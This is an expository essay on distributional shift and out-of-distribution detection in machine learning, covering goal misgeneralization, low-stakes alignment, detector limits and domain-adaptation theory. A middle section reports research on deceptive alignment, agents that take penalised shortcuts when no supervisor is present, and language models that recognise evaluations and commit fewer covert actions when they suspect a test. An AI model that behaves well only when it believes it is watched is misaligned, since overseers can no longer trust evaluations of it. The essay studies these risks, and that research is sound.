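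How often this happens in practice is much less clear. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so these reveal little about its frequency. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more systematically tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its pipeline alone. This is a better basis for judging frequency than a few striking cases, although the agents are still research models.

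Goal misgeneralization is hard for the 2016 approach to handle because the agent may have no reason for low confidence. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle contains the same monsters, walls and coins as the training levels, and the agent can still reach the right-hand end.

### When retraining can absorb the shift

If a wrong goal or a lost skill does little harm at first, developers can correct it after it appears. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* defines this condition precisely. A situation is low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much by itself, and what matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it before the losses add up.

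Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the data from one of them can affect its training. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The square root makes this useful because the limit on the loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. For a translation service where no mistake costs more than €1, with k at 100 and the constant at 1, the limit after a million decisions is €100,000, or ten cents per decision. After a hundred million, it is €1 million, or one cent per decision. If a single decision could cost €10 million, the limit after a million decisions would be a trillion euros, too high to offer any protection.

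Mathematicians can prove limits of this form when the loss function is convex, which roughly means it has a single valley for training to descend into. The loss functions of neural networks are generally not convex. Christiano argues that a similar limit should hold for them anyway and says the experiments he knows of broadly agree, but he does not claim a proof.

The argument also assumes that someone can judge the system's decisions in the new setting. The 2016 paper started from the opposite case, in which developers have few or no labels from the new distribution, p*. A spam filter comes close to meeting Christiano's condition, because users report missed spam within hours. In a hospital that learns the true diagnosis months after a scan, k is very large.

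An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows when an agent can recover from a distributional shift and when it can't. Their agent is rewarded for chopping trees, learns continuously, and can never reset its world. New trees grow faster when more are left standing. The agent is clumsy at first, so it always gains by chopping faster, but once it becomes good at chopping, it usually destroys the whole forest. The agent causes this shift itself, since its earlier experience came from a world full of trees. If a few trees can still grow back, it gets almost no reward for a long time and then learns to leave some standing. With the minimum growth rate set to zero, it still cuts down every tree, and no later learning can bring them back.

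Christiano presents the low-stakes setting as a simpler problem to solve first, without claiming that the real world meets this condition. Meeting it would require, among other things, that no AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. He adds that low stakes can still be dangerous, because people's situation could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which seems worth stopping, if they cannot understand what AI systems are doing.

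### Are most safety failures distributional shift?

The term "distributional shift" now covers lost skills, wrong goals and ruined forests, and it could arguably cover most safety failures. Developers would presumably not release a system that did serious harm in training, so if it does harm in use, something about its use must differ from its training.

The researcher Benjamin Plaut defends a limited version of this claim. He argues that many failures involve distributional shift, and that some shifts create an ambiguity no training data can resolve. A coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear tables cannot know whether breaking a vase would be good, bad or irrelevant. But he also lists exceptions. Developers may have seen a problem in training and not fixed it, or the problem may have been too rare for them to see. Several agents that are each safe alone may cause harm together.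 The technical problems behind privacy also have little to do with shift.

The exception for rare problems is larger than it may seem. Suppose a system fails badly once in a million uses, and its developers test it 10,000 times. They have a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If people then use it 100 million times, they can expect about 100 failures, even if p* equals p0.

Faulty rewards cause another large group of failures, and these can occur without distributional shift. In one of Leike and colleagues' games, a boat earns points for each arrow it crosses on a circular track. The agents learned to move back and forth instead of completing laps. They did this in training and would do it in any later race on the same track.

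With real products, it can be hard to tell which explanation applies. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave advice on shoplifting when a user asked for it. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the model was doing what it had been trained to do. One of its developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open.

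Plaut's limited version of the claim is more useful than the broad one, and the examples support it. The broad claim can be made true by counting every difference between training and use as a shift, including the fact that real harm is possible in use. But that makes it true by definition, so it no longer helps anyone find the cause of a failure.

### When recognising the change is the danger

Plaut also counts the change from being under human supervision to being outside it as a critical shift. This matters for deceptive alignment, a possibility that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers did not intend, and it behaves well in training because bad behaviour would lead them to change it. Shah and colleagues compare such a model with one that has the intended goal, and assume that the two behave identically throughout training,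 so no training score can distinguish them.

Better statistics for shifting data would probably not remove this worry. *Distributional Shifts*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that they would not, using the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The method makes no i.i.d. assumption, so strictly speaking its data cannot shift away from anything, and the amount it has to learn before it predicts well is limited. Yet one of its explanations could give the right answers until a wrong answer would be catastrophic. Wrong answers have consequences in use but not in training, so a model that can tell the two apart could behave differently in each.

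The *AI Safety Gridworlds* experiments include a simple case in which agents behave differently when unsupervised, without any distributional shift. An agent can take a long path to its goal or a shortcut, but it loses 30 points for taking the shortcut if a supervisor is present. A supervisor is present in half of all training episodes, and the agent can see when. Both Rainbow and A2C learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Unsupervised episodes were as common in training as supervised ones, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged them. The agents learned the behavior that was rewarded and had no hidden plan. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

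In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to recognise a new setting so that it would take more care there. A deceptively aligned model would instead take less care once it recognised that it was no longer in training. Recognising a change of setting therefore helps if the system responds with caution or tells someone, but does harm if the system uses it to decide when to behave well. A model might also be good at spotting tests yet unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, because these are separate abilities.

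#### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways of measuring it. Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use measures its ability to tell them apart. Searching its reasoning and answers for unprompted remarks about being tested measures how often it raises the subject, but would miss tests that the model might recognise without mentioning.

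In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from evaluations or real deployment. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned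 in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a test could become. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. Suppose it also recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests.

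| | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model takes for tests | 95% | 10% |
| Share the model takes for real use | 5% | 90% |
| Overall rate of misbehaviour | 0.7% | 9% |

The test underestimates the problem by a factor of 13. A thousand times as many runs would only give a more precise figure for the wrong situation, just as more held-out examples from p0 do not bound the error rate under p*.

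Tests can also make a model look less safe than it would be in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness in frontier models, notes that a model may behave badly in a test because it has detected that its simulated actions have no real consequences. A bad result can therefore be as hard to interpret as a good one.

Studies from 2026 disagree about what drives models' ability to tell tests from deployment and how much it matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to study six models. At each model's best layer, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, which is well short of perfect. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The paper also cites earlier evidence that awareness grows with model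 size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, instead finds that the main driver is instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. It finds no reliable gain from letting models reason at length.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output mentions being tested. This seems to conflict with the Apollo and OpenAI result, but a model's output may not show whether it has recognised a test, and the effect may depend on the model and the behaviour. The same paper also cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A high recognition score is therefore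 weak evidence that a model behaves differently in deployment.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem but may not remove it. The AI Security Institute's case study points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. Such a task is therefore good evidence of a test, and a model that is good at recognising unusual situations will be good at recognising the ones that most need testing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which cites a 2026 document from the AI company Anthropic, an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

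## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and harmful outcomes

People use "detecting a shift" to mean any of three separate things: checking whether the input comes from a new source, whether the model's answer is wrong, or whether the error matters.

### Five cases

An office buys new microphones that add a faint hum to every recording. Its transcription system has never processed audio with this hum, but it transcribes as many words correctly as before.

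A photograph can come from the same source as the training data and still have no single right label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies such photographs in ImageNet, where many pictures show several of the things a classifier has to choose between. If a picture shows a cat and a dog but is labelled "dog", a classifier that answers "cat" is counted as wrong, though the mistake would hardly matter to someone sorting a photo album.

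A bank's fraud model has learned that small gift-card purchases on Friday evenings are nearly always genuine. Thieves with stolen card numbers then start making purchases of the same size, in the same shops and at the same hours, but too few to change the overall pattern. The bank loses money because these purchases look familiar but the right answer for them has changed, which is called concept shift.

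A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong whichever label it gives a picture of an aeroplane. Li and colleagues point out that it may still be confident if the aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. For example, a classifier that recognises cats by their pointed ears might label the aeroplane "cat" with high confidence because of its wings and tail fin.

The CoinRun agent runs skilfully past the coin to the end of the level. In a game, it only misses out on ten points, but a warehouse robot with the same fault could spend a night delivering goods to the wrong shelf.

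The table gives the likely result for three kinds of detector, assuming that each does its own job well.

| Case | Sees only inputs | Sees only confidence | Sees later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New microphone, transcripts still right | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Ambiguous photograph from the training source | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm if someone checks the label |
| Fraud that looks like ordinary purchases | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm once cardholders complain |
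| Aeroplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier | Alarm | Possibly no alarm | Alarm once someone looks at the picture |
| Agent moving skilfully to the wrong goal | Probably no alarm | No alarm | Alarm if the score measures the intended goal |

The input detector flags the microphone, where nothing is wrong, and misses the fraud. The only error that the confidence detector will certainly catch is the ambiguous photograph, which is probably the least important of the five. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared the two approaches on 14 pairs of text datasets and found a similar split. Methods that model the text itself did better when its background features changed, while methods based on confidence did better when its meaning changed.

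A detector's alarm also gives little information about its cause. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several standard detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. Someone who sees only the score may be unable to tell a harmless unfamiliar input from a dangerous one.

Outcomes are the best evidence in all five cases, but they arrive late. By the time a cardholder complains, the money has gone. If the bank blocks a purchase, it may never learn whether the purchase was genuine. Someone also has to choose the right outcome to record. A log of how often the CoinRun agent reaches the end of the level would show excellent results even when the agent misses the coin.

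How much an error matters depends on what people do with the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a transcription system misheard a drug dose, a mistake that costs €10,000 on average, and a 30% chance that it misheard a word on a shopping list, a mistake that costs €1. The expected loss is €100 for the dose and 30 cents for the shopping list, so it is more important to check the dose, even though an error there is much less likely.

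In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) criticise researchers who judge how safely a system will operate by the accuracy of its out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. They write that these researchers "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD" (ID means in-distribution). A component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%, and a system may handle an unfamiliar situation safely.

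### Outside of what?

People disagree about what "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the common definition, which is any difference in distribution. They worry that researchers will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For example, a new microphone transforms the recordings, whereas aeroplanes belong to the complement of cats and dogs. A method that handles the change of microphone may not help with the aeroplanes.

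Most work on OOD detection is about new classes, such as the aeroplane, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Some researchers also want detectors to reject inputs under covariate shift, because performance usually drops there. That reason concerns wrong answers, and it does not apply to the microphone.

#### The training data

The training data is the obvious reference point for judging whether an input is unfamiliar, but it has no clear boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images step by step. A network's accuracy on them fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It is not obvious at which step the images became unfamiliar. They also cite a 2021 result that even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense, so a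 network has to extrapolate to them. On that strict view, only the training examples themselves are clearly inside the boundary.

#### The operational design domain

Engineers who build safety-critical systems use a different boundary, the operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of conditions in which they intend a system to work and argue that it is safe. They write it down before training, with limits such as the heaviest rain or strongest wind.

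Hodge and colleagues draw the relation between the domain and the model as a diagram of regions. The whole area, W, is everything a system could meet in the world. Within it lies C, the operational design domain. M is the part of C that the model covers, and small patches inside M, which they label B, are gaps where it failed to learn. They illustrate the regions with a detector of traffic signs for cars sold in Europe:

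- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, because nobody designed the car for it.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may lie inside C but outside M.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because of the way its developers tuned its training lies in B.

The domain gives engineers definite conditions to test against, and a car can often detect when it has left the domain, for example by measuring rainfall. But engineers set the boundary according to where they intend the car to drive, which may not match where the model works reliably. A sign detector built for European roads would probably read an American stop sign correctly, since the two look much alike, yet it may misread a rare sign within its own domain. The car might also drive well outside the domain, but the engineers' safety argument no longer applies there.

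The diagram also shows how easily the meaning of "out-of-distribution" can change. Hodge and colleagues describe M as in-distribution for the model but call the gaps inside it out-of-distribution. The first use refers to where an input comes from, and the second to how well the model handles it.

#### Where the model performs well

Guérin and colleagues propose to use the model's performance directly. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is right:

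scope of f = { x : f(x) is the right answer for x }

Two networks can learn from the same data and have different scopes, so the boundary belongs to the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes a similar point about average loss. It treats the expected loss in use as the expected loss under the training distribution plus a price for changing distributions:

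risk under p* = risk under p0 + Δ(f)

Δ depends on the model f as well as on p0 and p*. For the office's transcription system, Δ is about zero, however strongly an input detector flags the new recordings as different.

To find out how much the choice of boundary matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three image collections with nine foreign sets and used two types of network, which gave 54 tests. They knew where every image came from, so they could make the detector reject every foreign image and accept every familiar one. They then measured the share of the network's errors that the detector caught. In the 18 tests with new classes, the median was below 93%, and the errors it missed were on familiar images. The detector did worse when the foreign images were distorted or were adversarial attacks (images altered on purpose to fool the network).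 With distorted images, it also rejected many that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that OOD detection misses depends heavily on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and all foreign inputs wrong. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, a perfect OOD detector misses 500 of 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With 10,000 familiar inputs and only 100 foreign ones, it misses 500 of 600, or 83%. Even a perfect detector could therefore miss most errors in a deployment where most inputs are familiar.

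Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score detectors on the errors they catch. This is good advice for the laboratory, where the right answers are available. In deployment, nobody can look up whether a new input is within the model's scope, because that would require knowing the right answer. Engineers therefore usually reason about kinds of situation. A model's competence is the range of situations in which it meets a stated standard, such as at most one error in a thousand. Engineers can estimate this range from tests, but they need some sign that a new situation resembles the ones they tested.

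#### A competence score for driving

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tried to build such a sign for a trajectory planner, the part of a self-driving system that works out the path a car should take. They describe each traffic scene as a graph of lanes, crossings, vehicles and other objects within about 50 metres. A program then searches the graph for nine patterns, such as "approaches intersection" or "vehicle driving ahead", and counts how many training scenes contain the same combination. If that count is c, and n is the number the researchers consider sufficient, then

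coverage = min(n, c) / n

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Complexity is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1, for the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of the traffic. If n is 2,000, a combination that occurs 500 times in training has a coverage of 0.25. If its complexity is 0.4, its competence score is 0.15.

Braat and colleagues trained a planner on driving in Singapore and tested it in Boston. Higher competence scores were only weakly associated with smaller errors. The correlations with four measures of error ranged from −0.087 to −0.103, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. One of these measures, the miss rate, is the share of scenes in which the predicted path ended more than two metres from the real one. It rose from the lowest scores up to the middle range, although it should have fallen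 steadily as scores increased. In one scene with a low score, the planner correctly kept the car waiting behind another vehicle.

Braat and colleagues explain that a low score means the planner's output is unpredictable, so it may still be right. They also suspect that their graphs leave out things that affect performance. Thousands of scenes matched none of the nine patterns, including one in which the car seemed to be in a car park.

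Another reason to expect a weak result is that the formula uses only the training data and the scene, and nothing about the planner. A good planner and a bad one trained on the same data would get the same score for the same scene. Although the score is called competence, it measures distance from the training data, adjusted for difficulty.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data that more training examples would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from "limited, biased, or incomplete training data" (Manchingal, 2025, *Epistemic Deep Learning*), and the right additional data would reduce it.

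One way to separate them is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. Entropy, H, measures how unsure a prediction is: for a choice between two answers it is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 when one answer is certain. Then

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average on the right estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the networks estimates the epistemic part. Here are three invented results from ten networks that classify cats and dogs.

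| Picture | Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog together | All ten give 50–50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A rare breed of dog | Five are certain of "cat", five of "dog" | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| An aeroplane | All ten are certain of "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of uncertainty are relevant to whether the answer is wrong. Epistemic uncertainty can also suggest that the input comes from a new source, since the networks' predictions often differ where they had little training data. But this signal can fail, as in the aeroplane example, because networks that can only output "cat" or "dog" may all give the same answer for a picture that shows neither.

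Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited data from the training source, the range of plausible models shrinks to almost nothing, and so does the disagreement between them, even on aeroplanes. Foreign inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty does not measure whether an input is foreign. In their experiment on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, this kind of uncertainty became less useful for detecting foreign images as the amount of familiar data grew.

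Neither kind measures whether an error matters, because both are calculated without considering its consequences. The fraud model may also have little of either, since it learned from thousands of older purchases that were genuine.

Hodge and colleagues link epistemic uncertainty to new classes and new meanings, and aleatoric uncertainty to covariate shift. This pairing doesn't always hold. If a microphone's hum caused errors, developers could often remove them by training on recordings with the hum, so the uncertainty would be epistemic even though the shift is covariate. A blurred road sign can involve both kinds of uncertainty, because the blur may have destroyed the lettering and the model may also have been trained on too few blurred signs to use what remains. Hodge and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the pairing. They want monitors that can tell a blurred sign from a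 new one, because a car may have to handle the two differently. For example, driving closer might make a blurred sign legible but won't help the car interpret a new one.

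## What can be known without labels from the new setting

Without labels from the new setting, developers often assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues called this assumption "untestable" and worried that systems relying on it could fail silently. They were right that it can't be tested without labels, because unlabelled data doesn't show whether the right answers have changed. This affects every method that uses only unlabelled data.

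### The same data in two different worlds

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients under 60 to predict who will tolerate a drug. A clinic then uses the model for patients over 70, and it predicts that all of them will tolerate it. These predictions could all be right or all be wrong. The hospital's records, the clinic's patients and the model's predictions would be the same in either case. Only the patients' outcomes would differ, and nobody has recorded those yet.

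A deterministic detector given all of this data will give the same answer about whether the model is reliable at the clinic in both worlds, because the data are the same. In one of them, that answer is wrong. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help. A detector that answers "reliable" with probability r is wrong with probability r in the world where the patients do not tolerate the drug, and with probability 1 − r in the other. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. A million more patient records without outcomes would not change this, but a single outcome would show which of the two worlds is the real one.

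Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use a construction of this kind to study learners that must label every input. They prove that the error rates of any classifier such a learner produces add up to 100% across the two worlds, so the classifier does no better than chance in at least one of them.

Covariate shift can hold in both worlds. Suppose one in a billion of the hospital's patients was over 70 and reacted to the drug just as the clinic's patients do. The right answer for each input is then the same in both places, but a sample of 10,000 hospital records has only about one chance in 100,000 of including such a patient. So even someone who knew that covariate shift held could not tell whether the model works at the clinic.

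No one can check the assumption from unlabelled data either. If the hospital had treated thousands of patients over 70, and the manufacturer then changed the drug's formula, the clinic's unlabelled records of new patients would look the same whether or not the change affected them.

An OOD detector would detect that the clinic's patients are older, but it would raise the same alarm in both worlds. Some changes are also hard to detect. In another example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data occupy the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always 0, and the new data occupy the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. Any test that compares the share of each set falling within an interval finds almost no difference. A rule with a single cut-off can fit either set perfectly, but the rule that fits the training data gets nearly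 every new point wrong.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that, even assuming covariate shift, guarantees require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

### Reweighting the training examples

Developers who are willing to assume covariate shift can estimate the error rate under p* from labelled examples of p0, as long as p0 covers every input that occurs under p*. The method is importance weighting. Let loss(x) be the model's average loss on input x, which is the same in both settings because the right answers are. Then

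risk under p* = Σ p*(x) × loss(x) = Σ p0(x) × [p*(x) / p0(x)] × loss(x)

The last expression is a weighted average over the training distribution, where each example has weight w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x). An example three times as common in the new setting as in training counts three times. Estimating the weights requires only unlabeled inputs.

This estimate is right on average, but it can vary a great deal from one sample to the next. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the mean squared weight largely determines how much. It is easy to calculate when p0 is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and p* is the same curve moved a distance m to the right. The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and under p0

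mean of w² = exp(−m²) × mean of exp(2mx) = exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth n divided by the mean squared weight, in labelled examples from p* itself.

| Distance m | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 training examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | about 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | about 1 |

When m = 3, half of the new inputs are above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training examples are. The most extreme of those examples have by far the largest weights.

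Many small shifts can have the same effect as a single shift of three standard deviations. If a model uses 100 independent features and each moves by only 0.3 standard deviations, the squared shifts sum to 100 × 0.09 = 9, and the mean squared weight is again exp(9). Someone looking at the features one at a time might not consider any of them unusual.

A difference in spread can be worse for importance weighting than a difference in position. Cortes and colleagues consider bell curves with the same centre, where the new data spread ten times as widely as the training data. Although the training data lie in the middle of the new data, a few extreme training examples get weights that grow almost as fast as the sample size, and these examples determine which rule the method selects. In a two-dimensional experiment, they varied the ratio of the training data's spread to the new data's spread.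 At a ratio of 0.75, importance weighting quickly found a good rule. At 0.3, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. The mean squared weight is infinite when the ratio is below about 0.71. Cortes and colleagues also assumed that the weights were known exactly, whereas developers usually have to estimate them, which adds more error.

If covariate shift doesn't hold, reweighting can make a good model bad. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of cases that differ only in the new labels, so developers without those labels would have the same data in both. To illustrate with convenient numbers, suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and in training the right answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. The model can only say "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. The best cut-off for the training data is 0.7, which gets 10% of them wrong.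 If all the new inputs lie above 0.9 and the right answer there is still "yes", this rule gets every one of them wrong, while reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and gets them all right. If the right answer above 0.9 has changed to "no", the original rule gets every new input right and the reweighted rule gets every one wrong.

### A bound on the error in the new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume covariate shift. They prove an upper limit on the error in the new setting that holds for every rule h in a class H, such as all straight-line boundaries between "yes" and "no". With probability at least 1 − δ,

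error of h under p* ≤ error of h under p0 + d/2 + s + λ

- The error under p0 comes from ordinary labelled examples.
- The divergence d measures how different the two sets of inputs are, as far as rules in H can tell. Half of it is the largest change in how often two rules from H disagree. If two spam filters disagree on 3% of old email and 11% of new email, d/2 is at least 8 percentage points. Labels play no part in this. In practice, researchers approximate such divergences by training a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones; the better it does, the larger the divergence.
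- The sampling term s allows for having only k unlabelled inputs from each source. It equals 4 × √((2v·ln(2k) + ln(2/δ)) / k), where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way.
- λ is the lowest total error, under p0 and p* added together, that any single rule in H achieves.

Suppose a rule has a 5% error rate under p0, d/2 is 8 points, v is 10, δ is 5% and k is ten million. The sampling term is then 2.3 points. If λ is 2%, the error under p* is at most 17.3%. Raising λ to 50% raises this limit to 65.3%.

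Only λ requires labels from the new setting, because it includes an error rate under p*. This makes it more dangerous than the divergence. In the drug example, two rules that differ only for patients over 65 disagree about every patient at the clinic and none at the hospital. If H contains such rules, d/2 is 100 points, and the developers can see that the bound gives them no protection. With the odd and even points, the terms the developers can measure look excellent, since the divergence is close to zero and the error under p0 is zero, but λ is close to 100%.

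Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that, without labels from the new setting, no learning algorithm can guarantee success unless both the divergence and λ are small. Both conditions are still necessary under the covariate shift assumption.

For modern neural networks, the bound is more useful for explaining error in the new setting than for guaranteeing that it is low. With a VC dimension of one million and ten million unlabelled inputs, the sampling term alone exceeds 700 percentage points. Enlarging the class H can reduce λ, because there are more rules to choose from, but it can also increase the divergence and never reduces it.

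Even a few labels from the new setting help a great deal. By Hoeffding's inequality, 200 randomly chosen labelled examples from p* are enough to estimate a fixed model's error rate there to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and no assumption about how p* relates to p0. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also study training on a small number of labelled examples from the new setting together with many from the old one. In classifying reviews as positive or negative, choosing how much weight to give each set worked better than using either set alone or weighting all examples equally.

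### Learning to recognise foreign inputs

Detecting foreign inputs has limits too, though it seems easier than deciding whether the model is right about them. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studies this task, in which the foreign inputs may come from classes that never occur in training. The paper uses the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where a task is learnable if a learner with enough data will very probably come close to the best achievable result. Fang gives a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proves several impossibility theorems for settings where it is not. But Fang also argues that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

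Detection is difficult when the training source and a foreign source overlap, because a detector has to classify the same photograph the same way whichever source produced it. It is also difficult without foreign examples. A detector has to accept some inputs it has never seen, or it would reject nearly all new inputs from the training source, and a foreign source could happen to produce the same unseen inputs that the detector accepts.

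In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the size needed may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard.

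To see the difference, suppose familiar inputs fall into separate clusters and foreign ones fall between them. With 1,000 examples, a detector can learn the outlines of three clusters, but if there are 10,000 clusters, it will not have seen most of them. The sample needed is always finite, but it grows without limit as the number of clusters increases. The weaker standard is therefore less reassuring for safety than it may seem, because developers who don't know the number of clusters can't tell when they have enough data.

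### Learners that can say "I don't know"

The two-worlds argument applies to a system that must give a verdict. A system that is allowed to decline can avoid mistakes in both worlds by not answering about patients over 70, but in one of those worlds it turns away patients for whom it would have been right.

Taylor and colleagues saw promise in "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning for this reason. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a setting in which an adversary picks the correct rule from a set H that the learner knows, and then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know" and then sees the right answer (or a noisy version of it). With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer the learner gives must be within ε of the truth, and it must say "I don't know" fewer times than a fixed limit.

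They illustrate this with a bar where one of the n regular customers starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know which customers these are and wants to predict whether a given group will fight. There are n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles, or six if the customers are Ann, Bob and Cal.

On the first night, Ann and Bob come. They will fight if Cal is the peacemaker and won't otherwise, so the candidate rules give different predictions and the learner outputs "I don't know". A fight breaks out. This eliminates four rules, and Cal is the peacemaker in both of the remaining two. On the second night, Ann and Cal come. Both rules predict peace, so the learner correctly predicts peace for a group it has never seen. On the third night, Ann comes alone. The two rules give different predictions, so the learner outputs "I don't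 know" again. No fight follows, so Bob is the troublemaker, and the learner can now predict the outcome for every group.

The limit of N − 1 questions for N candidate rules applies here too, so with 20 customers the learner says "I don't know" at most 20 × 19 − 1 = 379 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group might have to say it for all 1,048,576 possible groups.

The set of rules can also be infinite. Suppose the price of a job is a weighted sum of three features with unknown weights. A job with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A job with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, even though the second and third weights are still unknown. The price of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, so the learner has to ask for it. With d features and no noise, it never has to ask more than d times.

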